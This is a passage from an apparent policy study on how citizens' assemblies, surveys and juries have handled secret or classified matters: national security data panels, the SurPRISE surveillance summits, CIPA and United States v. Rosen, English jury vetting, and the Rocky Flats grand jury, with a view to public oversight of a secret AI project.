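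Mongolia is the clearest case of a legal duty, though the duty is procedural. A 2017 law requires lawmakers to hold a deliberative poll before they amend the constitution, but does not require them to follow its results. Almost 700 people took part in the first poll that year, and parliament passed amendments in 2019.

| | Who was legally bound | What remained voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| France | Nobody, beyond the government's commitment to reply | Submitting, enacting or dropping each proposal |
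| Ireland | The state, once voters had approved an amendment | Calling the referendum |
| Gdańsk | Nobody, although the mayor had bound himself politically | Keeping the 80 per cent rule |
| Mongolia | Parliament, which had to hold a poll before amending the constitution | Following the results |

The members of a mini-public could not enforce their text against an unwilling government in any of these cases. A principle could therefore bind a secret project only if a statute or contract gave someone else the power to enforce it.

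### Lafont's objection

Some political theorists think that a mini-public should not have the last word even if the law allowed it. The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the best-known case for this view, most fully in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that people in a democracy should be able to regard the laws they obey as in some sense their own. A binding decision by a small group drawn by lot demands what she calls blind deference, because everyone else must obey people they did not choose, cannot remove and may never have heard of.

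Lafont disputes the usual argument for accepting an assembly's verdict, which is that its members are ordinary people and so decide as everyone else would if they had the time. She argues that the members resemble the public when they arrive, but the process is meant to change their minds. Once their views change, outsiders still hold the old ones and the resemblance no longer gives them a reason to accept the verdict, while if no views change, a survey would have done as well. The members also disagree among themselves, so a person who learns that the vote was 60 to 40 cannot tell which side she would have joined.

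Verfassungsblog argues similarly about France that another 150 people might have reached different conclusions under the same conditions, and that a whole nation could never deliberate as 150 people do. The members seem to have sensed their distance from the public, since they voted against submitting most of their measures to a referendum for fear that voters would reject them. Giraudet and colleagues describe mutual scepticism between the convention and the public. From the sixth session on, the organisers kept the drafting and small-group discussions confidential to shield them from outside influence.

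Lafont would keep mini-publics but have them address the public as well as officials. They could, for example, expose a gap between current policy and what informed citizens think, so that other people can take up the argument and decide for themselves.

Landemore replies in *Open Democracy* (2020) that any large society must hand decisions to a few people, and that elections do this too. Voters choose between candidates every few years but are not consulted on the hundreds of laws that follow. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve, whereas elections favour the well connected. Landemore also wants the process to be open, so that people outside the assembly can follow it, contribute to it and force a referendum on its decisions. This meets much of Lafont's objection, but only by taking the final decision away from the assembly whenever enough people contest it. Lafont can also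 answer that voters can at least remove a government, but have no such power over assembly members, who return to private life when their work ends.

The political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil defend a different kind of trust. Nobody can study every public question, so people rely on others for most of what they believe. A mini-public can act as a trustee, a body whose conclusions outsiders use as a guide because its members had time to study the issue and no career to protect. Outsiders need not trust it blindly if they can check how the organisers chose the members and the evidence. This argument best supports a mini-public that advises voters before a referendum, as in Ireland and British Columbia, because people who distrust the advice can still vote against it. It gives much weaker support to a body whose decision is final, and weaker still when secrecy prevents the public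 from checking the evidence.

Verfassungsblog adds that election is not the only source of legitimacy, since courts and independent agencies also make decisions without voters' direct approval. On this view, a mini-public needs a defined task and a fixed place in the legal system, and should not claim to speak for the whole people. That is a good argument for giving a mini-public limited powers, such as the right to set a few principles that parliament could later change.

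### Whether people outside accept the result

In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested whether outsiders actually resent a mini-public's decision. In an online survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium, they varied whether politicians decided alone or consulted a mini-public first, and what the government then did with the recommendations. Compared with a decision by politicians alone, consulting a mini-public tended to raise political support when the government adopted the recommendations in full, but lowered it when the government did not adopt them.

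The participants responded to a description, not to a decision that would cost them money or restrict what they could do. The experiment does not answer Lafont's objection, because people can be content to defer without good reason. But it suggests that ignoring an assembly is worse for a government than not holding one, which gives officials a practical reason to promise only what they can deliver.

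Evidence is mixed on whether real mini-publics increase public support for their conclusions. Giraudet and colleagues cite studies in the United States, Canada and Ireland that found an increase. But after surveying 1,003 people in France in spring 2020, before the convention's members published their proposals, and another 1,003 that autumn, they concluded that the convention had failed to generate significant support among the wider public. The surveys had no comparison group that was not exposed to the controversy over the proposals, so they cannot separate people's opinion of the assembly from their opinion of the measures or of Macron. Giraudet and colleagues recommend that governments state clearly, before an assembly begins, how they will follow up on its proposals.

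## The British citizens' panel on national security data

Members of the French climate convention could follow what happened to their proposals because very little about climate policy is secret. Intelligence agencies keep most of their work secret, so the public has much less information for judging it. In *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing*, Powell, Oswald and Janjeva (2025) used a survey of more than 3,000 British adults and a 33-member citizens' panel to ask when the agencies should be allowed to process personal data, and whether it matters if a person or a machine does the work. The study comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

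An earlier European project put similar questions about surveillance to about 1,800 people at day-long "citizen summits". Participants in both projects worked without classified information.

### Asking about purposes instead of operations

The British researchers could study a secret subject because they asked about kinds of data and reasons for using it. People can say whether MI5, the domestic security agency, should be allowed to search medical records to find terrorists without knowing how it found a particular suspect.

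The polling firm Savanta interviewed 3,035 adults online on 31 October and in November 2024. Savanta's *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025) explains that the firm weighted the answers by age, gender, ethnicity, region and occupation, and separately surveyed another 519 people aged 18 to 24. But people who worry about surveillance may be less willing to give a pollster personal details. If so, the survey would overstate support for the agencies despite the weighting.

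Hypothetical scenarios allow a panel to discuss such questions in more depth. A facilitator might tell members that an agency wants to scan the private messages of everyone in a city. A program would pick out people who may be planning an attack, and an analyst would read only the messages it selects. Members can ask how often the program is wrong, who approves the scan and how long the agency keeps the messages of innocent people. The facilitator can change one detail at a time, perhaps by raising the error rate or replacing the program with human readers, to find out when members withdraw their support. The members never learn whether the agency has such a program, so they have no secret to leak.

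The person who writes the scenario supplies the facts. If members approve a program that catches nine plotters in ten, they have not approved a real one that catches two in ten, so someone with access to the real program must check the description. The writer can also leave out the uses that would trouble people most. Meta had similar control over the agenda of the forums it funded on its own chatbots, but participants could at least try the product.

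### Support depends on the purpose

EuropaWire's *Public Opinion Divided on National Security Data Processing* (2025) gives the survey's figures for several purposes.

| What national security agencies would do with personal data | Support |
|---|---|
| Investigate terrorism and serious crime | 79% |
| Detect foreign governments' spies | 75% |
| Inform long-term national security strategy | 52% |
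| Create automated tools that predict behaviour | 42% |
| Share it with commercial organisations | 28% |

Respondents' support for the agencies' use of personal data depended on the purpose. Support fell by almost half between investigating terrorism and building predictive tools, which 42 per cent supported, 28 per cent opposed and about 30 per cent neither supported nor opposed. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* puts support for predictive tools at only one in ten, which conflicts with the 42 per cent and may refer to strong support alone. Powell and colleagues call the less supported purposes "non-operational", meaning that the agency is not using the data in a live investigation.

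The distinction matters for a secret AI project because training a model on personal data is a non-operational use. Officials who defended such training by citing public support for catching terrorists would be relying on the wrong figure, since catching terrorists is an operational use. They would also have to explain the role of private companies in the project.

Despite the large majorities in favour, more than 20 per cent of adults opposed processing by national security agencies for every type of data in the survey, including public posts on social media. Support for processing public posts was 61 per cent among people aged 55 and over but 49 per cent among those aged 18 to 34. Tech Monitor reports a similar gap between people the researchers classed as vulnerable (52 per cent) and everyone else (62 per cent). A panel of 33 people that matched the population would probably have only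 seven or eight opponents of any given use, and they could lose every vote. Organisers who wanted to hear the objections properly would have to give those members time to make their case, and should report the dissent along with the result.

### Whether a machine intrudes less than a person

Agencies have a reason to argue that automated processing is harmless, since it lets them search far more data. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) traces one version of the argument to the controversy that began in 2005 over surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Richard Posner, an American judge, claimed then that machines cannot invade privacy merely by collecting and processing data. The paper challenges this reasoning, which it describes as increasingly popular. If Posner were right, an agency could scan everyone's messages and invade privacy only when an analyst opened one.

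The British participants did not generally share his view. Neither the survey nor the panel showed a strong preference for human or automated processing, and Powell and colleagues conclude that the public does not see automation as inherently less intrusive. Oswald told the audience at the study's launch that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if nobody looks at it afterwards. An agency therefore cannot assume that people will accept a search just because no human carries it out, although public opinion cannot settle what counts as an invasion of privacy.

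Many panel members did support machine learning if they could have sufficient assurance about accuracy, fairness and human oversight. They cared about these at least partly for practical reasons, which a simple calculation can illustrate. Suppose a program scans a million people, 20 of whom are planning an attack. It correctly identifies 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

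999,980 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 innocent people

18 / (10,000 + 18) ≈ 0.0018

Although the program was right about 99 per cent of innocent people, fewer than one in 500 of the people it flagged would be planning an attack. If the errors fell mainly on one ethnic or religious group, the program would also be unfair, and the overall error rate would not show it. Computer Weekly reported that Brian Leveson, the judge who oversees the agencies' use of their surveillance powers as investigatory powers commissioner, warned at the launch that AI could allow investigations to cover far more people than before, with more "collateral intrusion" on people whom nobody suspects.

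The panel's demand for accuracy is therefore sensible, and members needed no secret information to make it. But they could not find out the error rate of any program in use, or which groups it wrongly flagged most often. A citizens' panel could set a maximum error rate for a secret project's model, but it would depend on someone else to run the tests and to choose test data that resembled real conditions.

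### Oversight that few people know about

Powell and colleagues report that people considered robust oversight a top priority in every context they were asked about, but understood very little about existing oversight. Sixty-one per cent of respondents also said they understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all, and 7 per cent said they understood it a lot. Only 15 per cent were fully aware of the agencies' powers to collect personal data without people's knowledge. Powell said at the launch that, according to earlier studies, the public's idea of national security is influenced a good deal by James Bond-style fiction.

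Most of the 79 per cent who supported processing data on terrorism and serious crime therefore had no clear idea of what the agencies are allowed to do. Opinion polls usually have this weakness, which is a good reason to add a panel whose members have time to learn. A panel of 33 is too small to estimate how many people in the country would change their minds, but it can show which facts matter to them.

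Whether learning more reassures or worries people seems to depend on which facts they learn. EuropaWire reports that many participants were surprised and reassured to hear about the legal safeguards on data collection. According to Computer Weekly, however, people were more concerned once they knew what the agencies do, such as collecting facial recognition data. A briefing that focused on safeguards could produce a more trusting panel than one that focused on powers, even if both were accurate. Organisers could test for this by presenting the safeguards and powers in a different order to different groups.

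Powell and colleagues go further and predict that greater public awareness of the oversight regime would probably increase trust significantly. This is plausible for people who assume that nobody supervises the agencies. But it is easier to learn that an overseer exists than whether it does its job well. According to Computer Weekly, the BBC reported in 2025 that MI5 had persuaded Leveson's office to change a report by giving it false information, and the office told the BBC that it had been "misled". People who heard about the office and this episode together might be less reassured. For a secret project, it matters more whether the public would be right to trust the overseer, which a survey of attitudes cannot establish.

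Demand for oversight probably extends beyond this small panel. CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which drew on more than 10,000 people across the UK, also found that they wanted independent oversight of all police uses of AI, including those for national security.

### The European citizen summits

The summits were part of SurPRISE, an EU-funded research project on surveillance, privacy and security. Officials often defend surveillance as a trade-off in which people give up some privacy for more security. SurPRISE's *Final publishable summary report* describes how this idea has led people to treat infringements of privacy as acceptable or even required. The researchers wanted to know whether citizens see surveillance as such a trade-off.

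They held 12 summits in nine European countries in 2014, soon after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance had made the subject controversial. The countries were Austria, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Norway, Spain, Switzerland and the UK. Participants in each country considered two of three technologies:

- Smart CCTV, which compares camera images with images in a database.
- Smartphone location tracking, which records where a phone's user goes.
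- Deep packet inspection, which can read the content of messages as they travel across the internet.

Dibb, Ball and Degli Esposti (2025), in *Developing the Citizen Summit Method*, describe how they adapted a format that Washington, D.C. used in 1999 to consult 3,000 residents about the city's plans. They thought the original relied too much on yes-or-no votes and failed to record people's reasons, so they used graded voting scales based on published research and added written notes of the discussions.

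Before the event, participants received by post an illustrated magazine explaining each technology's uses, benefits and limitations. The researchers tested the magazine on members of the public three times. They also filmed interviews with experts from industry, regulators, security bodies, campaign organisations and universities, and edited them into a seven-minute film about each technology. These experts gave a wider range of views than the Belgian panel on AI heard.

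At the British summits, participants spent 90 minutes on each technology. They watched the film, voted with keypads, discussed the technology for 45 minutes at tables of eight or nine, and voted again. Each table later wrote a recommendation. Experts appeared only on film and the timetable had no session for questioning them, so participants who doubted a claim could discuss it with one another but could not ask the expert for evidence.

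#### Who took part

The two British summits took place in Birmingham and had 214 participants in total. A market research company recruited some of them in a shopping centre and others by phone or from its list of contacts, and offered them a £100 shopping voucher as a reward. The company used quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, education and occupation but did not draw people by lot. A quarter of the participants said they belonged to an ethnic minority, a higher share than in the country at the time, and shoppers in central Birmingham cannot represent people in rural Scotland. Dibb and colleagues' description of the sample as "strictly representative" of the nation's demographic profile is therefore too strong.

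Birmingham was, however, a good choice for a study of surveillance. In 2010, residents protested against a dense network of number-plate cameras in a mainly Muslim part of the city. Some participants may therefore have known about surveillance not only from the magazine but also from their own experience, which no agency can classify.

#### Trust in the agency

The researchers found that people did not directly trade privacy for security. Their support depended much more on what they thought of the agency that would use the technology. Degli Esposti, Ball and Dibb (2021), in *What’s in it for us?*, divide trustworthiness into three beliefs about an agency:

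- **Benevolence:** it cares about citizens' welfare and acts in the community's interests.
- **Competence:** it does its job well.
- **Integrity:** it follows acceptable moral values and does not abuse its power.

The researchers used quantile regression to relate these beliefs to support for each technology. Ordinary regression estimates how average support changes as trust rises, while quantile regression makes separate estimates for people with different levels of support. It can therefore show whether opponents and supporters care about different things.

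Perceived benevolence mattered for all three technologies. Competence and integrity also mattered for location tracking and deep packet inspection, which put people's data at greater risk than the third. Opponents were especially concerned about integrity. People seem to ask more of an agency when it has more power to harm them. If that pattern extends to AI, managers of a secret project who want to win over its opponents would need to show both that the project works and that they would not abuse it.

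The evidence for this is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. Someone who already likes surveillance may think well of an agency for using it. The researchers also measured perceptions, which an agency could improve through publicity without changing its conduct. Officials could do a great deal of harm if they read the result as advice on how to gain public acceptance.

British participants had little trust to begin with. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement about security agencies that use the technology.

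| Statement | Smart CCTV | Deep packet inspection |
|---|---|---|
| They are trustworthy | 30% | 31% |
| They are competent | 31% | 29% |
| They are concerned about citizens' welfare as well as national security | 45% | 41% |
| They do not abuse their power | 16% | 12% |

People could also answer that they were neutral or unsure, so the last row does not mean that more than 80 per cent thought the agencies abused their power. Being unsure is a reasonable answer for someone with no access to the agencies' records.

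#### More worried, but still in favour

The British participants became more worried about privacy during the day. The share worried about their own privacy rose from 35 to 69 per cent, and the share worried about privacy in society rose from 46 to 65 per cent. Thirty per cent said their attitude to the technologies had become more negative, twice as many as said it had become more positive. Yet at the end of the day, 90 per cent believed that they help to improve national security.

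The Belgian and Swiss panels had instead grown more favourable to AI, after hearing mostly from people who worked with it. The summits' films included campaigners and the magazine covered controversies, which may explain some of the difference. But the subjects also differed, and the summits had no comparison group. A government that wanted a panel to approve a secret project would have a reason to leave critics out of the evidence.

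Participants also asked for information they had not received. One man asked who the agencies were and "who do they answer to?" Participants at one table asked for statistics on how deep packet inspection had benefited the public, including the number of interceptions. Others asked for guarantees about who held their data, and most opposed letting private companies operate the technologies or handle the data.

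#### Limits of the method

Dibb and colleagues argue that their version of the summit produces high-quality scientific evidence while remaining deliberative. It produced much better evidence on attitudes than a series of yes-or-no votes would have, but the deliberation was limited. Participants had only forty-five minutes to discuss a technology that many people have never heard of, and around a hundred survey questions took up much of the rest of the day. Keypads and a shared screen also required short, simple questions, which are poorly suited to asking about a rule with exceptions.

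Background noise prevented the researchers from recording the discussions word for word, so they relied on notes by facilitators and note-takers. Facilitators also guided each table towards a shared recommendation. Participants could write individual comments on postcards, but a table's official text may have left out one person's strong objection. That could be a serious omission on a subject such as surveillance, where a few people may bear most of the harm.

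The recommendations went into the project's report to the European Commission. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, about 2,000 people took part, including those at a series of smaller meetings, and the project led to 16 policy recommendations and a tool to help officials involve citizens in security decisions. Neither the Commission nor any security agency was obliged to follow the recommendations.

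### Effectiveness and need

At both the summits and the British panel, people without security clearances reached judgements that officials could use. They distinguished between purposes, asked for specific safeguards and objected to commercial involvement. An assembly could turn most of this into rules for a secret project, such as a ban on passing personal data to companies or a requirement that a person review any decision against an individual. People can settle such rules without reading an agency's files, because the rules depend on how they want the state to treat them.

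In Birmingham, 77 per cent of participants considered smart CCTV effective for security, although only 31 per cent considered the agencies that used it competent. These views are compatible, since an incompetent agency can have an effective tool. But participants had only the magazine, the film, their own experience and each other's opinions to go on. They could not compare the number of crimes the cameras had helped to solve with the number of false alarms, so the 77 per cent figure is evidence of a widespread belief but not a useful measure of how well the cameras worked.

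Whether a programme is needed is even harder to judge, because it can work and still be unnecessary. Judging need requires knowing how serious the threat is and whether a less intrusive method would deal with it. Facilitators at the summits could prompt participants to discuss alternatives. Participants could suggest more police officers or better street lighting, but they could not work out which alternative would be enough to deal with a secret threat.

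Publishing the statistics that participants asked for would help a little. The total number of interceptions in a year reveals no target and probably few methods, and a secret AI project could similarly publish how often its model had failed a safety test. But the number of interceptions doesn't measure their benefit, because an agency could intercept a million messages without preventing anything or prevent an attack by intercepting one. Officials who choose which figures to release can also choose flattering ones. An independent person would need to select the cases, read the files and ask what would have happened without the programme to find out whether it justified the loss of privacy.

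## Juries that hear classified evidence

The British citizens' panel worked with hypothetical cases because nobody could show its members real classified information. Jurors in an espionage or terrorism trial, however, may have to read a classified report or listen to a secret recording before deciding whether the accused is guilty. American courts let them do so without any background check. In England and Wales, the government may first search police and intelligence records for the names of potential jurors.

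### How an American court prepares secret evidence

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) in 1980, largely in response to "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to disclose secrets at trial so that the government will drop the case. Other defendants need a secret to prove their innocence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016), the Act is meant to help judges tell the two apart.

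Suppose prosecutors charge a former official with giving a reporter a classified assessment of a foreign missile. The official says newspapers had already printed everything in it, and she wants to show the jury the assessment beside the articles. The steps below follow the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024).

1. She must tell the court and the prosecutors in writing which classified information she expects to disclose. If her notice is inadequate, the judge may stop her from using it.
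2. The government can ask for a hearing on whether the assessment is relevant and admissible. The judge holds it in private if the Attorney General certifies that a public hearing could disclose secrets. The judge must give written reasons for the ruling on each item.
3. If the judge admits the assessment, the government may offer a substitute, either a summary or a statement admitting the facts that the assessment would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it leaves her "substantially the same ability" to defend herself.
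4. If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still block disclosure. The judge must then dismiss the charges, unless a lesser remedy would serve justice better, such as dropping one charge or ruling against the government on the disputed point.
5. At trial, the jury gets the original, the substitute or an edited version, depending on the outcome of the earlier steps.

American courts cannot overrule the government's decision to classify the assessment, but the government may lose the case if it keeps relevant evidence secret.

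Jurors often receive a substitute for classified evidence. *Keeping Government Secrets* (Reagan, 2013), a guide for federal judges, describes a case in which the defendant claimed that Israeli secret police had tortured him into confessing. Instead of producing classified evidence on interrogation, the government admitted for the purposes of the trial that the officers were authorised to use hoods, handcuffs and shackles. The judge told the jurors that they would hear such substitutes and must decide how much weight to give them. A mini-public that received summaries of secret documents would need a similar warning, because members who mistook a summary for the full evidence would trust it too much.

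Jurors can also see the classified material itself. Security rules that the Chief Justice issued in 2010 do not require jurors to be investigated or cleared, and do not limit their access to classified evidence introduced at the trial. The judge should consider warning them not to disclose it. Judges do not need clearance, but their law clerks do, and defence lawyers generally do. The government can therefore share a secret with uncleared citizens for a public purpose without breaking its own rules.

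Courts have been more cautious when a case involves a lot of secret material. In 1977 a federal appeals court considered a civil case between the defence contractors Loral and McDonnell Douglas unsuitable for a jury, because whoever decided it would have to see so much confidential and secret material. Most of what a secret AI project produces would be classified, so its managers could make the same argument against showing that material to a citizens' panel.

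### The silent witness rule in *United States v. Rosen*

An American court can show jurors classified evidence without making it public, but the Constitution limits how often it can do so. The fullest discussion of those limits comes from the prosecution of Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, former employees of the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC. The government charged them with conspiring to pass national defence information to unauthorised people, including journalists and foreign officials.

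In *United States v. Rosen*, Ellis (2007) explains that information counts as national defense information only if the government guards it closely and its release could harm national security. A document's classification helps to prove this but does not settle it. As the judge, Ellis had no power to second-guess the classification, but jurors could have concluded that a classified document contained nothing worth protecting. No mini-public described so far has had a comparable power.

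#### What the prosecutors proposed

The prosecutors wanted to present most of the classified evidence under the silent witness rule. A witness would direct the jurors to a passage by page and line number without speaking its contents aloud.

| Evidence | What the jurors would get | What the public would get |
|---|---|---|
| Classified documents | The full text, on paper or a private screen | A version with the secrets removed |
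| Recordings | The whole conversation, through headphones | Static in place of the secret parts |
| Names in testimony | A key to the codes | "Country A" or "Foreign Person Y" |

The codes would change during the trial so that outsiders could not work them out. Monaco might be Country A for one witness and Country B for the next. The jurors would have no security clearances, but the judge would order them never to disclose what they learned. Ellis noted that clearing jurors would take a lot of time and effort, and doubted that the constitution would allow a court to exclude people for failing the clearance investigation.

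#### Why Ellis refused

Ellis rejected the plan because he read CIPA as allowing substitutes for classified evidence only if the jury and the public received the same ones.

The plan would also have severely hampered the defence. The defendants wanted to argue that news reports had contained essentially the same information as the supposed secrets. Their lawyer would have had to compare a classified sentence with a published one and ask the government's expert why the difference mattered, which is nearly impossible if nobody may say either sentence aloud. The shifting codes would probably have confused the jurors too.

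Ellis's remaining objection was that the plan closed much of the trial to the public. He said openness had practical benefits, such as discouraging witnesses from lying and prosecutors from abusing their power. The prosecutors had originally argued that the trial would stay open because people could still sit in the courtroom. Ellis called this absurd, since spectators would not have understood what they heard. The public would also be unable to follow a citizens' panel on a secret project if it broadcast its meetings but conducted them in code.

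The government had not shown how publishing each item would harm national security. Ellis added that the government's willingness to trust uncleared jurors with the information made it hard to believe that it needed such strict protection. This argument is weaker than the others, because telling a jury under a judge's orders is much less risky than telling everyone. It could also discourage officials from trusting citizens with secrets at all, if they expect a court to treat that trust as evidence that the secrets are unimportant.

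His better objection to the proposed order of silence was that it would probably lead jurors to assume the information was a dangerous secret, when they had to decide, among other things, whether it was. He also doubted that anyone could enforce the order after the trial. A citizens' panel would face a similar problem if it had to judge whether a project kept too much secret, because its members would already have signed papers based on the premise that the secrecy was justified.

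#### The test, and how the case ended

The prosecutors later narrowed their request to use the rule from 18 minutes and 24 seconds of recordings and 36 documents to 6 minutes and 45 seconds and one document. During eleven days of closed hearings, Ellis approved it for 4 minutes and 6 seconds, about 1.6 per cent of the more than four hours of recordings.

Ellis's second 2007 opinion in *United States v. Rosen* gives the test. The government must show that:

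- it has an overriding reason for closing part of the trial;
- the closure is no broader than that reason requires;
- no reasonable alternative exists, such as a substitute that the jury and the public both see;
- the defendant can make substantially the same defence as with full public disclosure and no codes.

He also recognised that the codes might fail. If a witness testifies openly that his job concerns a particular country, it may be easy to guess which country is "Country A".

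Lamb (2008), in *The Muted Rise of the Silent Witness Rule in National Security Litigation*, regards the decision as a victory for the rule and a possible way to save civil cases that now collapse because the evidence is a state secret. But the decision allowed the rule for only four minutes of tape, which no jury heard. In 2009 an appeals court upheld Ellis's rulings on the substitutes, some of which he had ordered over the government's objection. That May, prosecutors dropped all the charges, citing the difficulty of proving the defendants' intent and the classified information that a trial would disclose.

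Other courts have shown jurors small amounts of secret evidence. In the 1986 case of *United States v. Pelton*, the judge closed five minutes of a trial lasting several days so that jurors could hear recordings without the public learning a surveillance target's identity. In another case, jurors received a little classified information that the court had withheld from the defendant, and an appeals court later held that this was improper.

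### Jury checks in England and Wales

English courts can hear secret evidence *in camera*, with the jury present but the public excluded. The government has more control over who sits on such a jury than it does in the United States. Court officials check every potential juror for criminal convictions that disqualify them. In a few cases the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, can permit a further search called an authorised jury check.

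The Attorney General's Office's *Jury vetting* (2012) allows background checks on jurors only in national security cases where the court is likely to hear some of the evidence *in camera*, and in security or terrorist cases where a juror's extreme beliefs could prevent a fair trial. The Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service, must apply for the check, and the Attorney General must personally approve it. The police then search their own records, and the check may also extend to MI5's. Officials may not make general inquiries about a juror, but they may confirm the identity of anyone about whom the records raise serious doubts.

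If the search finds something worrying, the prosecution may, without giving a reason, ask the person to "stand by", which in practice removes them from the jury. The Attorney General must approve this step as well, and needs strong grounds to believe the juror might be a security risk, give in to improper pressure or be influenced in reaching a verdict.

The prosecution can instead challenge a juror "for cause". According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Jury Vetting*, the side making the challenge must produce evidence, and the judge decides. Asking a juror to stand by requires neither evidence nor a judge's decision. The defence used to have the right to remove a few jurors without explanation, but Parliament abolished it in 1988 and left the prosecution's right in place.

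#### Whether vetting favours the state

Jury vetting became a public controversy in 1978, during the trial of two journalists and a former soldier under the Official Secrets Act. The government published its guidelines that year. In 1980 the next Attorney General, Michael Havers, narrowed them to allow checks only in security and terrorist cases, and only against the records of the police special branches, which dealt with national security. He told MPs that the situation had been "almost a free-for-all" before the guidelines existed.

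Hansard (1980), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that several MPs were dissatisfied. Jeffrey Thomas said it would be an outrage if potential jurors felt the authorities were choosing them as "placemen or parrot voices" of a legal establishment. He also worried that people would avoid jury service if they thought the state was snooping on them. Clement Freud suggested that an independent judge help decide what the defence could learn from the checks. Christopher Price argued that each revision of the guidelines risked weakening the tradition of a random jury, and asked for an annual report to Parliament.

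Havers replied that any right to object to jurors makes a jury less random. He also gave an example of a juror no court would want: the jury pool for a terrorist trial included the mistress of a man hanged abroad the week before. But another of his examples shows how removing a juror without giving reasons can harm an innocent person. The prosecution had removed a respected accountant because his name was on a list, possibly of targets, found in a defendant's possession. Nobody could explain this during the trial, and the press and public were left to suspect the accountant.

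Under the guidelines, prosecutors should not use their right in order to shape a jury or gain a tactical advantage. The guidelines also cover extreme views of any kind, so in principle they would exclude a juror who was too eager to convict. But police and intelligence agencies have more reason to keep files on radicals and protesters than on people who trust the government completely, so searching these files probably removes more of the state's critics than its supporters. This bias would do even more damage on a panel set up to represent the public's views on policy.

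The size of this effect is hard to judge. The Director of Public Prosecutions must record which jurors the prosecution removes, but sends the record to the Attorney General only so that he can monitor the guidelines. Havers hoped that requests for checks would be rare. When a later Attorney General renewed the guidelines, he said he had consulted the courts, the judiciary, the Ministry of Justice, the police and the prosecutors, among others, but did not mention defence lawyers (Hansard, *Jury Checks and Crown's Right of Stand By*, 2012).

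### The Rocky Flats grand jury

In 1989 an American court asked 23 citizens to serve on a special grand jury investigating a nuclear weapons plant. Unlike a trial jury, a grand jury decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a crime. It meets in secret and hears the prosecutor's evidence, with no defence lawyers present.

The Rocky Flats plant made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons 16 miles from Denver. Rockwell ran it for the Department of Energy. In June 1989 about 75 federal agents searched the site for evidence of environmental crimes, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The grand jury began work that August.

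#### How the jurors broke with the prosecutors

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats* (1993), the jurors met for one week a month for about two years, heard 110 witnesses and received more than 2,000 exhibits. A worker testified that he had warned about leaking blocks of hazardous waste, and that his foreman had told him to cap the soft ones with concrete to fool inspectors. A government inspector said the plant's manager had built a fence to keep him away from the blocks.

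By August 1991 the jurors wanted to charge Rockwell, its successor EG&G and eight managers, three of whom worked for the Department of Energy. They also planned a public report that would criticise the regulators and call for the plant to close permanently. They did not know that the prosecutors had been negotiating with Rockwell for nine months. In November the prosecutors told them that the settlement would charge no individuals and that the law did not allow the report.

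The jurors refused to approve the deal. They kept meeting without the prosecutors and wrote their own charges and report on one juror's computer. Nineteen of the 23 signed the report. The US Attorney, the chief federal prosecutor in Colorado, declined to sign the charges, so they had no legal force. Two days after the jurors handed in their work in March 1992, Rockwell agreed to plead guilty to ten environmental crimes. The fine was 18.5 million dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury’s Accusations in A-Plant Case Released*.

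The jurors' independence is striking because they had heard almost everything from one side. One of them, the hairdresser Shirley Kyle, said that the lead prosecutor had convinced them what to do. They turned against the prosecutors only after the prosecutors had changed course. The US Attorney suspected that one juror, a lawyer who had criticised the plant before, had influenced the others, but they rejected this as an insult to their intelligence. If the jurors had heard only from the plant's managers, they might never have objected.

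#### What silenced them

*In Re Grand Jury Proceedings* (Finesilver, 1993) explains why the court would not release the grand jury's full report. Judge Sherman Finesilver, who had convened the grand jury, held that the relevant law allowed reports only on organised crime and related misconduct by officials. He also found that the report accused identifiable people and made claims without enough evidence. He regretted the outcome and insisted that the jurors could have written an acceptable report.

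The jurors might have done so with a lawyer's help. The prosecutors had helped build the case for two years but gave the jurors no professional guidance on the report. The Los Angeles Times blames many of the report's faults on this. By contrast, the French climate convention had six lawyers to help turn its ideas into legislation. A panel on a secret project would need a lawyer who did not work for the project, and clear rules from the start on what it could publish.

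Finesilver asked the government to propose a shortened version of the report for possible release, although the jurors had criticised a government department. The court released a redacted version in early 1993. Meanwhile, a document presented as the report had leaked to the press, and a website later published it as the complete report (Special Grand Jury 89-2, 1992). Finesilver wrote that the jurors had never submitted the leaked document to him, so it may differ from the official report.

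Some jurors spoke to reporters, and the federal government began investigating the jurors for leaks. The Justice Department eventually announced that it would take no action, a decision that Frontline's television documentary *Inside Rocky Flats* reported the same day. The law professor Jonathan Turley then tried to get the jurors immunity so they could testify to Congress. According to *Grand Illusions* (1997), he believed he was within 24 hours of succeeding when a leak to a news magazine ended the attempt in late 1993.

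Turley later asked the court to hear eighteen of the jurors. According to Westword's *Gag Reflex*, he argued that much of what they had investigated had since become public, partly through federal officials, and that the public most needs to know when the government itself is under investigation. The new US Attorney opposed even a closed hearing, and the judge sealed an outline of what the jurors wanted to say (Calhoun 1997).

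Grand jury secrecy, not classification, kept the Rocky Flats jurors silent. Finesilver based their duty of silence on their oath and on Rule 6 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which protects the secrecy of grand jury proceedings. In 1997 the jurors were asking the court to release them from that oath, but a release would not have allowed them to disclose classified information. The best-documented testimony concerned waste, spills and attempts to deceive inspectors. A few of the 2,000 exhibits may have been classified, since they came from a weapons plant, but there is no good evidence that the jurors saw such material. The case therefore shows that officials can silence a citizens' body without classifying anything, but it does not show that citizens can handle nuclear secrets.

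### Where the comparison with an AI panel fails

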